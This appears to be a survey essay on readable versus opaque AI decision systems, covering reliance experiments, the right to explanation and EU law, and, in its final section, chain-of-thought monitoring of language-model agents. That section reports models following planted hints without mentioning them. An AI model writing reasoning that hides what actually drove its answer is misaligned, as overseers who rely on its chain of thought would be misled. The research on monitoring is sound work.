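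Suppose doctors on their own choose the right treatment for 80 patients in 100, while the card is right for 87 and the network for 90. If doctors follow the network half the time and the card four-fifths of the time, whether or not the advice is correct, they will treat 85 patients correctly with the network and 85.6 with the card. At these accuracies, the card leads to more correct treatments only if doctors follow it more than about 1.4 times as often as the network.

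Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy can be a lethal prejudice too. They add that even if doctors' preference for readable systems is irrational, designers have reason to build them, because a system that doctors refuse to use helps nobody. London could answer that a hospital should first try to change the doctors' minds, for example by showing them trial results. He could also reply that the trials he proposes measure what happens to patients, so they would show if doctors fail to pass on a system's benefits. Since Hatherley and colleagues don't reject opaque systems in principle, both sides could accept the result of such a trial. They disagree mainly about what to do before a trial has been run. London puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers the less accurate model, while Hatherley and colleagues think accuracy alone doesn't justify that presumption.

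*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) collects evidence that people often use accurate advice badly. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the verdict of a system that was right 86% of the time. Their accuracy was 55.5% before they saw the verdict and 53.9% afterwards. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their answer 72% of the time.

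People can also rely on a system too much. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Those whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, and spent less time and effort.

Buijsman adds that opacity makes mistakes harder to correct. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the reason was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour. Subtler faults are harder to trace, and people can't challenge the reasoning behind a decision without knowing what that reasoning was. An opaque system that starts out more accurate may therefore improve more slowly than one whose errors people can diagnose.

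A defender of accuracy could draw the opposite lesson from the hotel experiment. The system alone would have been right 86% of the time, far more often than the people it advised, so perhaps it should have made the decisions. Buijsman assumes a person will have the final say in high-risk settings, where the EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight. His argument is much weaker where human oversight isn't required. He also concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against using it. The recruiters made less effort because their assistant was accurate, and a readable model can be accurate too.

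His solution is to keep the opaque model away from the final decision. He describes a sepsis system that suggests which tests to run, so that doctors make the diagnosis from results they understand. In a breast-screening study, an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists and worked independently of the other. A patient went for further tests if either found something suspicious. A health insurer lets a system approve straightforward claims but passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Anyone whose claim fails can therefore get an explanation from the person who rejected it.

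These arrangements keep much of the benefit of an opaque model without making people defend its reasoning. They work only when the task divides suitably. A network that recommends a new drug dose every hour is harder to use this way, because its output is almost the decision itself.

### Do people catch more errors when they can see the model?

One argument for readable models is that people who see how a model works will know when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum. Some could see the weights and others saw only the predictions. In three of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two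 facts about the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But they did not follow it more closely than people with the opaque eight-fact model followed theirs, even though everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the predictions.

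The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to get wrong. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see this weight were less likely to correct the price than people who could not.

| Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the three-bathroom price |
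|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 750 | Prices closer to the US average | Worse |
| 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. The effect of the warning fits this explanation. If they are right, a hospital could show doctors an alert about unusual patients, or ask for their own judgement first, and display the model's details only on request.

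The participants were not experts, and the experiments covered only one kind of model and one task. Doctors who use the same card every day might do better. The experiments also provide some evidence for readable models, because the researchers chose which apartments to use by reading the weights and seeing that the model overvalued bathrooms. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule in much the same way. Experts with time to study a readable model can find its faults before anyone uses it, even if a busy user looking at a single case does not.

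*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can see how it works. In the study, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use an additive model whose predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average. Half the participants saw the model's curves before they started. Some participants had to choose whether to use its predictions unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, and the rest could change them freely.

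Among participants who had to choose, 63.9% of those who saw the curves used the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not (p = 0.72). Letting participants adjust the predictions raised use much more, from 51.1% to 73.9%. If doctors behaved like these participants, they would follow the card only about 1.06 times as often as the network, less than the 1.4 times required in the earlier calculation.

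People who saw the curves had an average error of 109 bicycles, compared with 116 for the others. This difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction in all three groups, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect this small reliably. The study therefore does not rule out a modest benefit. Participants saw the curves only once, at the start, and nobody checked whether they had studied them.

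### Experiments with post-hoc explanations

Many more experiments test post-hoc explanations of opaque models, though these bear less directly on readable policies. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Also highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

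Written explanations have had mixed results. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI model, and adding analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the predictions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that the effect of explanations depends on the task. In visual problems, most of the improvement came from the AI's prediction alone, and no type of additional information did significantly better than another. In verbal logic problems, people did best with explanations written by a language model, probably because they can check a written argument step by step, while a highlighted patch on an image gives them little to check. Buijsman cites other studies in which explanations designed to make an answer easier to verify reduced over-reliance.

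Explanations sometimes help clinicians too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched how good the AI was. In one study that mixed correct and incorrect advice, explanations helped clinicians accept the correct advice and reject the incorrect advice. But three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) proposes comparing each explanation with no explanation, which can show whether the explanation raises trust without improving decisions.

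Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, suggests that whether the advice is right matters more consistently than whether it comes with an explanation. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when the advice was correct and fell by 7 when it was wrong. At those rates, a system would have to be right more than 70% of the time to improve their accuracy overall. This supports London, since people who often miss a model's errors need a model that makes few of them.

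In reply to the disappointing results, Buijsman infers that today's post-hoc explanations have not given people any real understanding, because those who receive them are usually no better at predicting what the model will do. If so, the experiments don't show whether understanding would help. The explanations may well contain the information needed to make these predictions. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found that when a computer, rather than a person, rebuilt predictions from one type of explanation, they had an AUC of 0.895, almost equal to the additive model's.

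This answer doesn't work for the apartment experiments. People who saw the two-fact model could predict its output better than anyone else, but they did not correct its mistakes more often. Understanding how a model works and noticing when it doesn't suit a case seem to be separate skills, and a readable model directly helps only with the first.

### Is there a double standard?

London's third premise leads to a charge of inconsistency. Zerilli and colleagues, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, observe that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. If a hospital lets a doctor act on a judgement that nobody can inspect, it seems unfair to reject a more accurate machine for the same fault. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* proposes holding AI to the standard of explanation we expect from people rather than to an unattainable "mathematical clarity".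 But if a doctor's after-the-fact explanation is good enough, an opaque network with a post-hoc explanation might be too.

Buijsman replies that a doctor's explanation can be useful even if it describes her thinking imperfectly, because other people can judge the reasons she gives. Suppose she says she withheld a drug because the patient's kidneys were failing. A colleague can check the kidney tests and what the drug does to kidneys, even if the doctor really acted on a hunch. Buijsman thinks people explain important decisions to one another because doing so leads to better decisions.

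This is a good reason to want a justification for each decision, but a weaker reason to want an interpretable model. The colleague could check the justification in the same way if a machine had produced it. But the colleague can't tell from the justification alone how the doctor or the machine will treat the next patient, and a readable policy has an advantage over both in that respect.

Doctors and machines also differ in scale. Colleagues may notice one doctor's blind spot, but hospitals that use the same model share its mistakes, which justifies stricter checks before anyone adopts a model. London can accept this and still ask why the checks should be explanations. Researchers can run a model on thousands of past cases and change one fact at a time to see how its prediction changes, which they can't do with a doctor. But this method would have revealed the asthma pattern only if someone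 had thought to change "asthma" from no to yes and seen that the predicted risk fell.

People also apply a double standard to mistakes. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reports that doctors and patients generally tolerate errors by AI less than errors by human doctors. If a machine misdiagnoses five patients in 100 and a doctor misdiagnoses eight, rejecting the machine for its errors leads to three more misdiagnoses per 100 patients. That choice is hard to defend when the errors are equally serious and the figures come from a sound trial. Demanding more explanation from machines than from doctors is easier to defend, because people can question a doctor and hold her responsible. Even where that demand is unfair, a hospital could treat the two alike by asking its doctors for better reasons rather than asking less of the machine.

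## Whether people are owed an explanation even when it makes decisions worse

The replies to London mostly defend explanations as a means to better decisions, so a good enough trial could prove them wrong. A right to an explanation would not depend on the trial's result, because an institution would have to explain its decisions to people even when doing so made the decisions somewhat worse. Philosophers have mainly discussed this right for welfare offices, employers and lenders, which hold power over people who can't easily go elsewhere.

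### A debt notice and the right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses a program that the Australian government used to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the program assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The program divides her $13,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $500 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. She then receives a notice demanding money she doesn't owe.

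If the notice gives only the sum, the recipient can't tell what went wrong. Once she knows that it was calculated by averaging her income, she can use her payslips to dispute it. Campaigners publicised the method, and Vredenburgh reports that people could then correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own cases.

The fruit picker lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests and values to decision-makers and to act in light of their rules. If she had known the rule in advance, she could have objected that seasonal workers don't earn evenly. Later she could have planned for the rule, and she could have had the mistake corrected after it was made. This ability matters most in institutions that people can't avoid and where some people set rules for others. Officials may abuse their power, and even honest ones don't know everyone's circumstances.

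Rights restrict what other people may do, so an important interest is not enough to create one. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh holds that a restriction amounts to a right only if it protects an important and widespread interest from a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and is not so burdensome that anyone affected could reasonably reject it. She considers any kind of opacity a threat, so her argument covers opaque bureaucracies as well as neural networks.

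The explanations she has in mind describe rules. To object to a rule or contest its use, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan ahead, they need to know what behaviour generally leads to the outcome the rule rewards, such as which habits help borrowers repay their loans. They don't usually need to know what an official was thinking or how a program processed their particular file.

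Evidence of unfair treatment is often not enough for people to contest it. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint of discrimination. Vredenburgh thinks most people without such a father would not have complained, because they wouldn't have seen what was wrong with using the test. To see that, they would need to know why employers considered it relevant to the job.

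### What the right would cost

A useful explanation must be true and easy to understand, which is difficult for a complicated system. Writing a separate explanation for each person would help but might cost too much. Vredenburgh proposes describing the system's rules in general terms and giving people free access to an expert, such as a caseworker. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and could no longer phone a caseworker to ask which paper or signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice unfair patterns that no single claimant could.

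If general descriptions were enough, an institution could keep a complex model, deciding claims with a network and explaining the decisions with a simpler surrogate. The right to an explanation then usually wouldn't make decisions less accurate. The Australian case can't show whether this is true, because the averaging rule was already simple and publicising it made decisions better.

When someone appeals a decision, a surrogate can conflict with the model it is meant to explain. Suppose a benefits office decides claims with a network and publishes a short list of rules that nearly matches it. In every 1,000 claims, the network refuses 30 that the published rules would grant. It is right about 20 of these and wrong about 10. If the office lets claimants win by showing that they meet the rules, it will pay 20 people who aren't entitled. If it sides with the network, it will turn away 10 people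 who are entitled, and all 30 will have received an explanation that doesn't fit their case. Letting the claimants win makes the rules the real policy for these claims, so the office loses some of the network's accuracy. The office may reasonably accept that loss, since wrongly refusing someone money for rent is often worse than wrongly paying it.

Vredenburgh accepts that the right to an explanation should sometimes rule out an opaque system. When little is at stake, the right doesn't apply. When a system distributes important benefits that people compete for, fairly abstract explanations may be enough, as long as everyone is equally well placed to use them. But when it imposes serious harms or decides on entitlements, people must have the opportunity to learn how to satisfy the rules, and an institution may not use a system that denies them this.

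The right can therefore require a policy that makes more mistakes. In the imaginary benefits office discussed earlier, the points list wrongly refused 60 of every 1,000 people entitled to the benefit, and the network wrongly refused 40. If nobody can explain the network adequately, Vredenburgh's view favours the list. But these figures count errors before any appeal. If one in ten of the people the network wrongly refuses win on appeal, 36 refusals remain wrong. The list does equally well if its readable reasons enable 24 of the 60 to win their appeals. If fewer win, the list leaves more people without money they are owed than the network would. Vredenburgh doesn't say how large that loss can be before people could reasonably reject the arrangement.

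### Explanations for the public

If the office correctly refuses a claim and the claimant doesn't care why, she may have no complaint, but the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the rest of the public still could. His argument starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Computers can concentrate this power. The head of the company behind COMPAS, the reoffending model, can affect bail decisions in many American jurisdictions at once by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, only legislatures and courts could do that.

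Lazar argues that good results aren't normally enough to justify power. The people who hold it must also follow proper procedures, such as applying known rules consistently, and must have a right to that power, which typically comes from the public's authorisation. The public can't enforce these conditions, or withdraw its authorisation, unless it can tell whether officials meet them. Lazar therefore sets a publicity requirement, under which any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find this out.

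Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret computer system that keeps no record of its choices. One of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. The town did choose this constable, but he cannot prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to give the constable authority over you and failed.

Officials owe the duty to explain mainly to the community, so they needn't explain every decision to everyone. They must be able to explain the system, or a particular decision if someone asks, and where secrecy matters they can explain it in private to the public's representatives. A claimant who doesn't want an explanation can't release officials from their duty to everyone else. The duty also covers some companies, such as platforms that enforce copyright law for the state, because they exercise power on the public's behalf.

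Lazar wants officials to reveal which rules a system applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a tiny change in the data would reverse its decision, and who is responsible for it. The Australian program would have failed on the rules alone, because it applied an averaging rule that, according to Lazar, it should not have used. An office could supply much of this information about an opaque network by keeping records and running tests, so opaque policies can largely meet the publicity requirement.

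Lazar's demand for reasons is harder to meet. He thinks the public should have some access to the considerations behind decisions officials make in its name, so that it can endorse or reject them. He compares a society that relies on inscrutable models to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope. Even if everything goes well by luck, that person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison is less persuasive for a model with a tested record. Someone who trusts a weather forecast without understanding the computer model behind it still has a good reason to take an umbrella.

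Lazar answers those who think accuracy matters more by saying that one could defend dictatorship the same way, yet people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. He accepts that patients would prefer an unexplained treatment if it works better. But researchers can verify treatments in trials, and patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, who want the same outcome. A welfare office that saves money by refusing claims has different interests from its claimants. Lazar's argument therefore gives a hospital little reason to prefer the card once a trial has shown that more patients survive under the network, but it gives a welfare office a strong reason to be able to explain its system.

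### Public reason and justification without explanation

Philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls hold that a state may coerce people only on grounds that no reasonable citizen could reject, whatever their religion or moral outlook. This idea, called public reason, would forbid a benefits office from refusing unmarried parents because officials disapprove of how they live. A network trained on past decisions might have learned that pattern. Until someone checks what the network relies on, the office can't honestly claim that its grounds are acceptable to everyone.

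But public reason concerns justification, and an official can justify a decision without explaining how it came about. As Lazar points out, Rawls requires only that the state's coercive acts be justifiable. The office might defend its network by arguing that it wrongly refuses fewer people, a reason nearly everyone would accept as relevant.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions better than seeing how the algorithm works. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes the reasons that led to a decision from the reasons that count in its favour. It concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

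Suppose a network refuses a claim because of the applicant's foreign surname, and a caseworker then finds that her savings are above the legal limit. The savings justify the refusal, but an applicant with the same savings and a local surname would have received the money, and nobody could learn that from the justification. Lazar therefore thinks that justifying a decision can't show that officials used their power properly. The office could discover the unequal treatment without knowing how the network works, by testing the network on pairs of applicants who differ only in surname.

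### Would something else protect people better?

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a general explanation of an automated system. They argue that in most cases such a right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what matters. If it is unnecessary or second-best, Vredenburgh is wrong that explanations protect people better than the alternatives. If it is impossible to satisfy, no institution can have a duty to provide the explanations.

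A caseworker could instead recheck every refusal without waiting for an appeal. This would help people who don't realise they have a case or are too ill to make it, and an explanation might then add little. A defender of explanations can reply that a recheck only shows whether the office followed its existing rules. If the caseworker also averaged the fruit picker's income, the recheck would confirm her debt. She still wouldn't know which records to keep next year, and she couldn't object to a rule she had never heard of.

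Karlan and Kugelberg also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. For instance, governments set safety limits for chemicals using evidence that most citizens can't follow. This criticism applies to laws that single out automated decisions, but less to Vredenburgh and Lazar, who expect human officials to explain themselves too.

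Some opponents of a right to an explanation concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. But a rare harm can be serious enough to justify protecting everyone. Many countries guarantee all defendants a lawyer, even though few defendants are innocent people who would be convicted without one. Anyone defending the right to an explanation still has to show that the harm is serious, which is easier for a lost income than for a rejected job application when other employers are hiring.

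### Judging systems by their outcomes

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) agrees that explanations would be valuable if people could get them. They could help someone judge whether a decision was fair, work out what to do next, or see that a system harms society. But people often need to know more than which factor tipped a decision. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The bank may use this factor because it indicates responsible borrowing, or merely because it tends to go with wealth. The applicant needs to know which to judge whether the refusal was fair.

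Taylor doubts that such explanations are available. In a complex system, it may be impossible to identify the decisive factors reliably. Even if researchers could identify them, a program has no reasons for using those factors, and she compares asking for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. She also doubts that the burden is tolerable, since a right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced.

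Taylor proposes that we evaluate what automated decisions do instead of asking for the reasons behind them. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify action, whatever goes on inside it. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which concerns the hostility women face rather than what misogynists think.

A defender can answer that the reasons belong to people. Someone at the bank decided what the model should predict and which data to give it, and can say why. Taylor notes that companies usually keep such reasons secret, but a right to explanation could require companies to disclose them. This answer is weaker when nobody chose the pattern a network has found in the data. The bank can then give its reasons for using the network, but perhaps not for relying on that pattern.

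Outcomes can also be hard to measure when people don't receive explanations. Suppose a benefits office counts a refusal as correct unless someone overturns it. Its network wrongly refuses 40 people, of whom five appeal successfully if they get no reasons and 20 if they do. Recorded errors are therefore four times as high with explanations, although the network makes the same decisions. Independent checks on a random sample of refusals would solve this problem. But even perfect statistics wouldn't help the fruit picker decide what to do about her own debt. Taylor also admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve purposes such as protecting people's autonomy.

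### When the criteria emerge along the way

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) ask whether the interest in self-advocacy can support a right to explanation. They argue that an explanation serves this interest only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. They also argue that reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria instead of setting them in advance.

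A company hiring the first head of a new laboratory might start with a list of qualifications, then realise after meeting the candidates that it most needs someone who can settle disputes between engineers and biologists. If the hiring panel may use only checkable criteria fixed beforehand, such as degrees and years of experience, it can explain its choice truthfully but may hire the wrong person. If it relies on its overall judgement, it may choose better but be unable to say for certain what decided its choice, and outsiders couldn't check its account anyway. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI systems.

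They object to Vredenburgh's claim that the loss in decision quality is tolerable. They argue that if requiring full explanations systematically makes decisions worse, the interest in self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to them. Where institutions do owe such explanations, the duty rests on legality, fairness or trust. This objection barely weakens the case for explaining a refused benefit, because the law defines who is entitled and the office must be able to show that it applied the law.

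Vredenburgh could reply that she asks for less than Cordasco and Véliz assume. The panel could give the rejected candidates a general reason, such as the need for someone who can manage disagreement. She also leaves open how far the right extends in the labour market, and notes that American discrimination law requires employers to justify a hiring practice only once statistics suggest it is unfair. Cordasco and Véliz could respond that such a general reason is hard to check and doesn't help a candidate much with the next application.

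It is less clear how far their objection applies to learned policies. Someone has to choose a numerical measure of success before learning begins, and the computer discovers only which features predict it. Treating septic shock is open-ended in that nobody knows in advance which measurements matter, but doctors do know what they are trying to achieve. For noisy predictions such as loan defaults, a readable model may also be about as accurate as an opaque one, in which case the conflict between explanation and accuracy doesn't arise.

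Some arguments for explanation don't depend on what people can do with it. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which using automated systems sometimes violates. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, regard giving adequate reasons as part of respecting people's agency. They also worry that inscrutable algorithms will gradually reduce how much of public life humans can explain. A loss of accuracy doesn't refute either view, since people can deserve respect even when respecting them makes decisions worse. But Grant and colleagues treat a violation as a weighty but not decisive reason against opaque systems, so someone still has to weigh it against the harm of extra mistakes.

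### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Article 22 also protects people from decisions a machine makes alone, if these change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. Where the law permits such decisions, people can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result. A recital, which helps interpret the regulation, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Scholars disagreed for years about whether these provisions created a right to explanation.

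In February 2025, the EU's top court ruled that a customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract was entitled to an explanation. The explanation had to enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Austrian phone company had refused her because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

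MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that the company doesn't have to hand over the algorithm itself.

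Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on certain high-risk systems, including those that score loan applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help.

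The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Council of the EU's statement *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Article 86 concerns stand-alone systems, but it is in the Act's chapter on enforcement rather than among the requirements for high-risk systems, so its starting date may not have changed.

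None of these provisions requires an organisation to use an interpretable model or accept lower accuracy. A lender can comply while using a neural network if it can truthfully explain how the network used the applicant's data, but it is doubtful that it can. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* warns that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to be a basis for overturning decisions. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts examined explanations of automated decisions about a bank's customers and judged that customers couldn't use the explanations to understand a decision, verify that it was lawful and fair, or contest it.

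A lender that can't explain its network adequately would have to replace it or stop basing decisions on it. The law would then reduce accuracy if the network was better than the readable alternatives. SCL's *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* reads the GDPR roughly this way, arguing that a company can tell people its criteria only if it knows them, so its algorithm can't be a complete black box. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in the courts, likewise treats the right as a requirement on how developers design a system. *An Uninterpretable Right*, however, regards such rights as reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning differ so deeply.

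The right to human intervention could reduce accuracy more directly, because a reviewer may overrule a correct decision. In the experiment with hotel reviews, people did much worse than the system that advised them. But a claimant can give a reviewer in a benefits office facts that the system never had, an advantage the participants in the experiment lacked.

The imaginary hospital would probably face neither requirement, so these provisions would leave it free to choose the network over the card. AI in medical devices mostly counts as high-risk under the Act's rules for products, and Article 86 doesn't apply to systems in that category. Article 22 doesn't cover advice if the doctor genuinely makes the decision.

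## Readable reasoning in language-model agents

A network that recommends drug doses produces only a number. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are also very large neural networks, but many write out pages of reasoning before they answer. Companies now use them as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, searching the web or sending messages. In decision-process terms, the state is all the text the agent has received and written so far, and an action is whatever it writes next, including any command. The policy is as opaque as any other large network, but anyone with access to the written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, can read it before the agent acts.

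A chain of thought does not show the whole rule, as a short decision tree does, but unlike a post-hoc explanation, it can be part of how the model reaches its decision. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the transformer architecture, which nearly all leading models use. A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each new word, and the result of a late layer can get back to an earlier one only through the words the model writes and then reads. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers. On easier tasks, a model may write out reasoning only because it tends to, and could reach the same action without it.

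### Readable, faithful and predictive text

Suppose a purchasing agent writes "Supplier A is cheaper, so I will order from A" and then does so. This reasoning is readable, and it is faithful if price determined the choice. If the agent in fact picks whichever supplier is listed first, the reasoning is unfaithful. A reader could still use it to predict this order, but would wrongly expect the agent to choose A next time if B were listed first and A were still cheaper. Reasoning can also be faithful but unreadable, for instance if it consists of abbreviations that only the model uses.

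Readability is the easiest of these properties to measure. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the reasoning of five models on hard questions the models had answered correctly. It rated legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contained every step needed to reach the answer). The models averaged 97% to 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. But no people rated the texts, and Emmons and colleagues say that their scores do not measure faithfulness, since reasoning can be fully legible even if it has no bearing on the answer.

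To test faithfulness, researchers have planted hints in questions, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it, according to Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. Du and colleagues themselves looked at single steps of reasoning. They treated each step, a, as an action and measured its importance as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

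V(s) is the probability that the model will end with a given answer if it continues from the text so far, and Q(s, a) is that probability after it also writes step a. Both were estimated by having the model finish the text 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, but this changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of one point. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the correct answer from about 52% to 94%.

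Two steps in a language model's reasoning can look equally important on the page, and it seems that a reader can understand every line without knowing which one decided the outcome. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that mattered, capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Training a model to find these steps helped a lot when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right. The reasoning came from small models doing mathematics, and people might judge it better than the language models did.

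The closest tests of whether reasoning helps a reader predict an agent also use programs instead of people as readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue a stronger model's unfinished reasoning. A more direct test would compare how well people predict an agent's next action after reading its reasoning with how well others predict it from its earlier actions alone. People who predict an agent well may still oversee it poorly. In the apartment-price experiments, the people who could best predict the simple model were no better at correcting its mistakes.

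### The prover-verifier experiments

The clearest evidence that readability can reduce accuracy comes from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less optimised models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

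Kirchner and colleagues then also trained a model to write solutions that were easy to check. This large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a verifier built with about a thousandth of the computing power judged them. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then practised two roles, earning reward in the first for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the second for incorrect solutions that did. The convincing but incorrect solutions went into the verifier's next round of training, which made it harder to fool. By the end, contractors could judge solutions from the first role as well as they had judged the original model's.

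This method improved accuracy about half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% for this method and 80% for training on correctness alone, which implies that the model started at around 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the shortfall a "legibility tax". The shortfall was large in their experiment, but they used only one type of problem, with known answers, and contractors given more than 45 seconds might have coped better with the unreadable solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

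Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answers. This avoided most of the loss of accuracy that comes from training one model to do both. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They suspect that the original method did so badly partly because its prover had to write a proof without reasoning first. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

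A translation is enough for a maths problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It is less useful for an agent about to transfer money. There may be no proof that the transfer is right, so the reader needs to know what prompted it, and the translator can only give a post-hoc explanation. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility, which lets people verify a solution, from an account of how the model reasoned.

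### What changes as models improve

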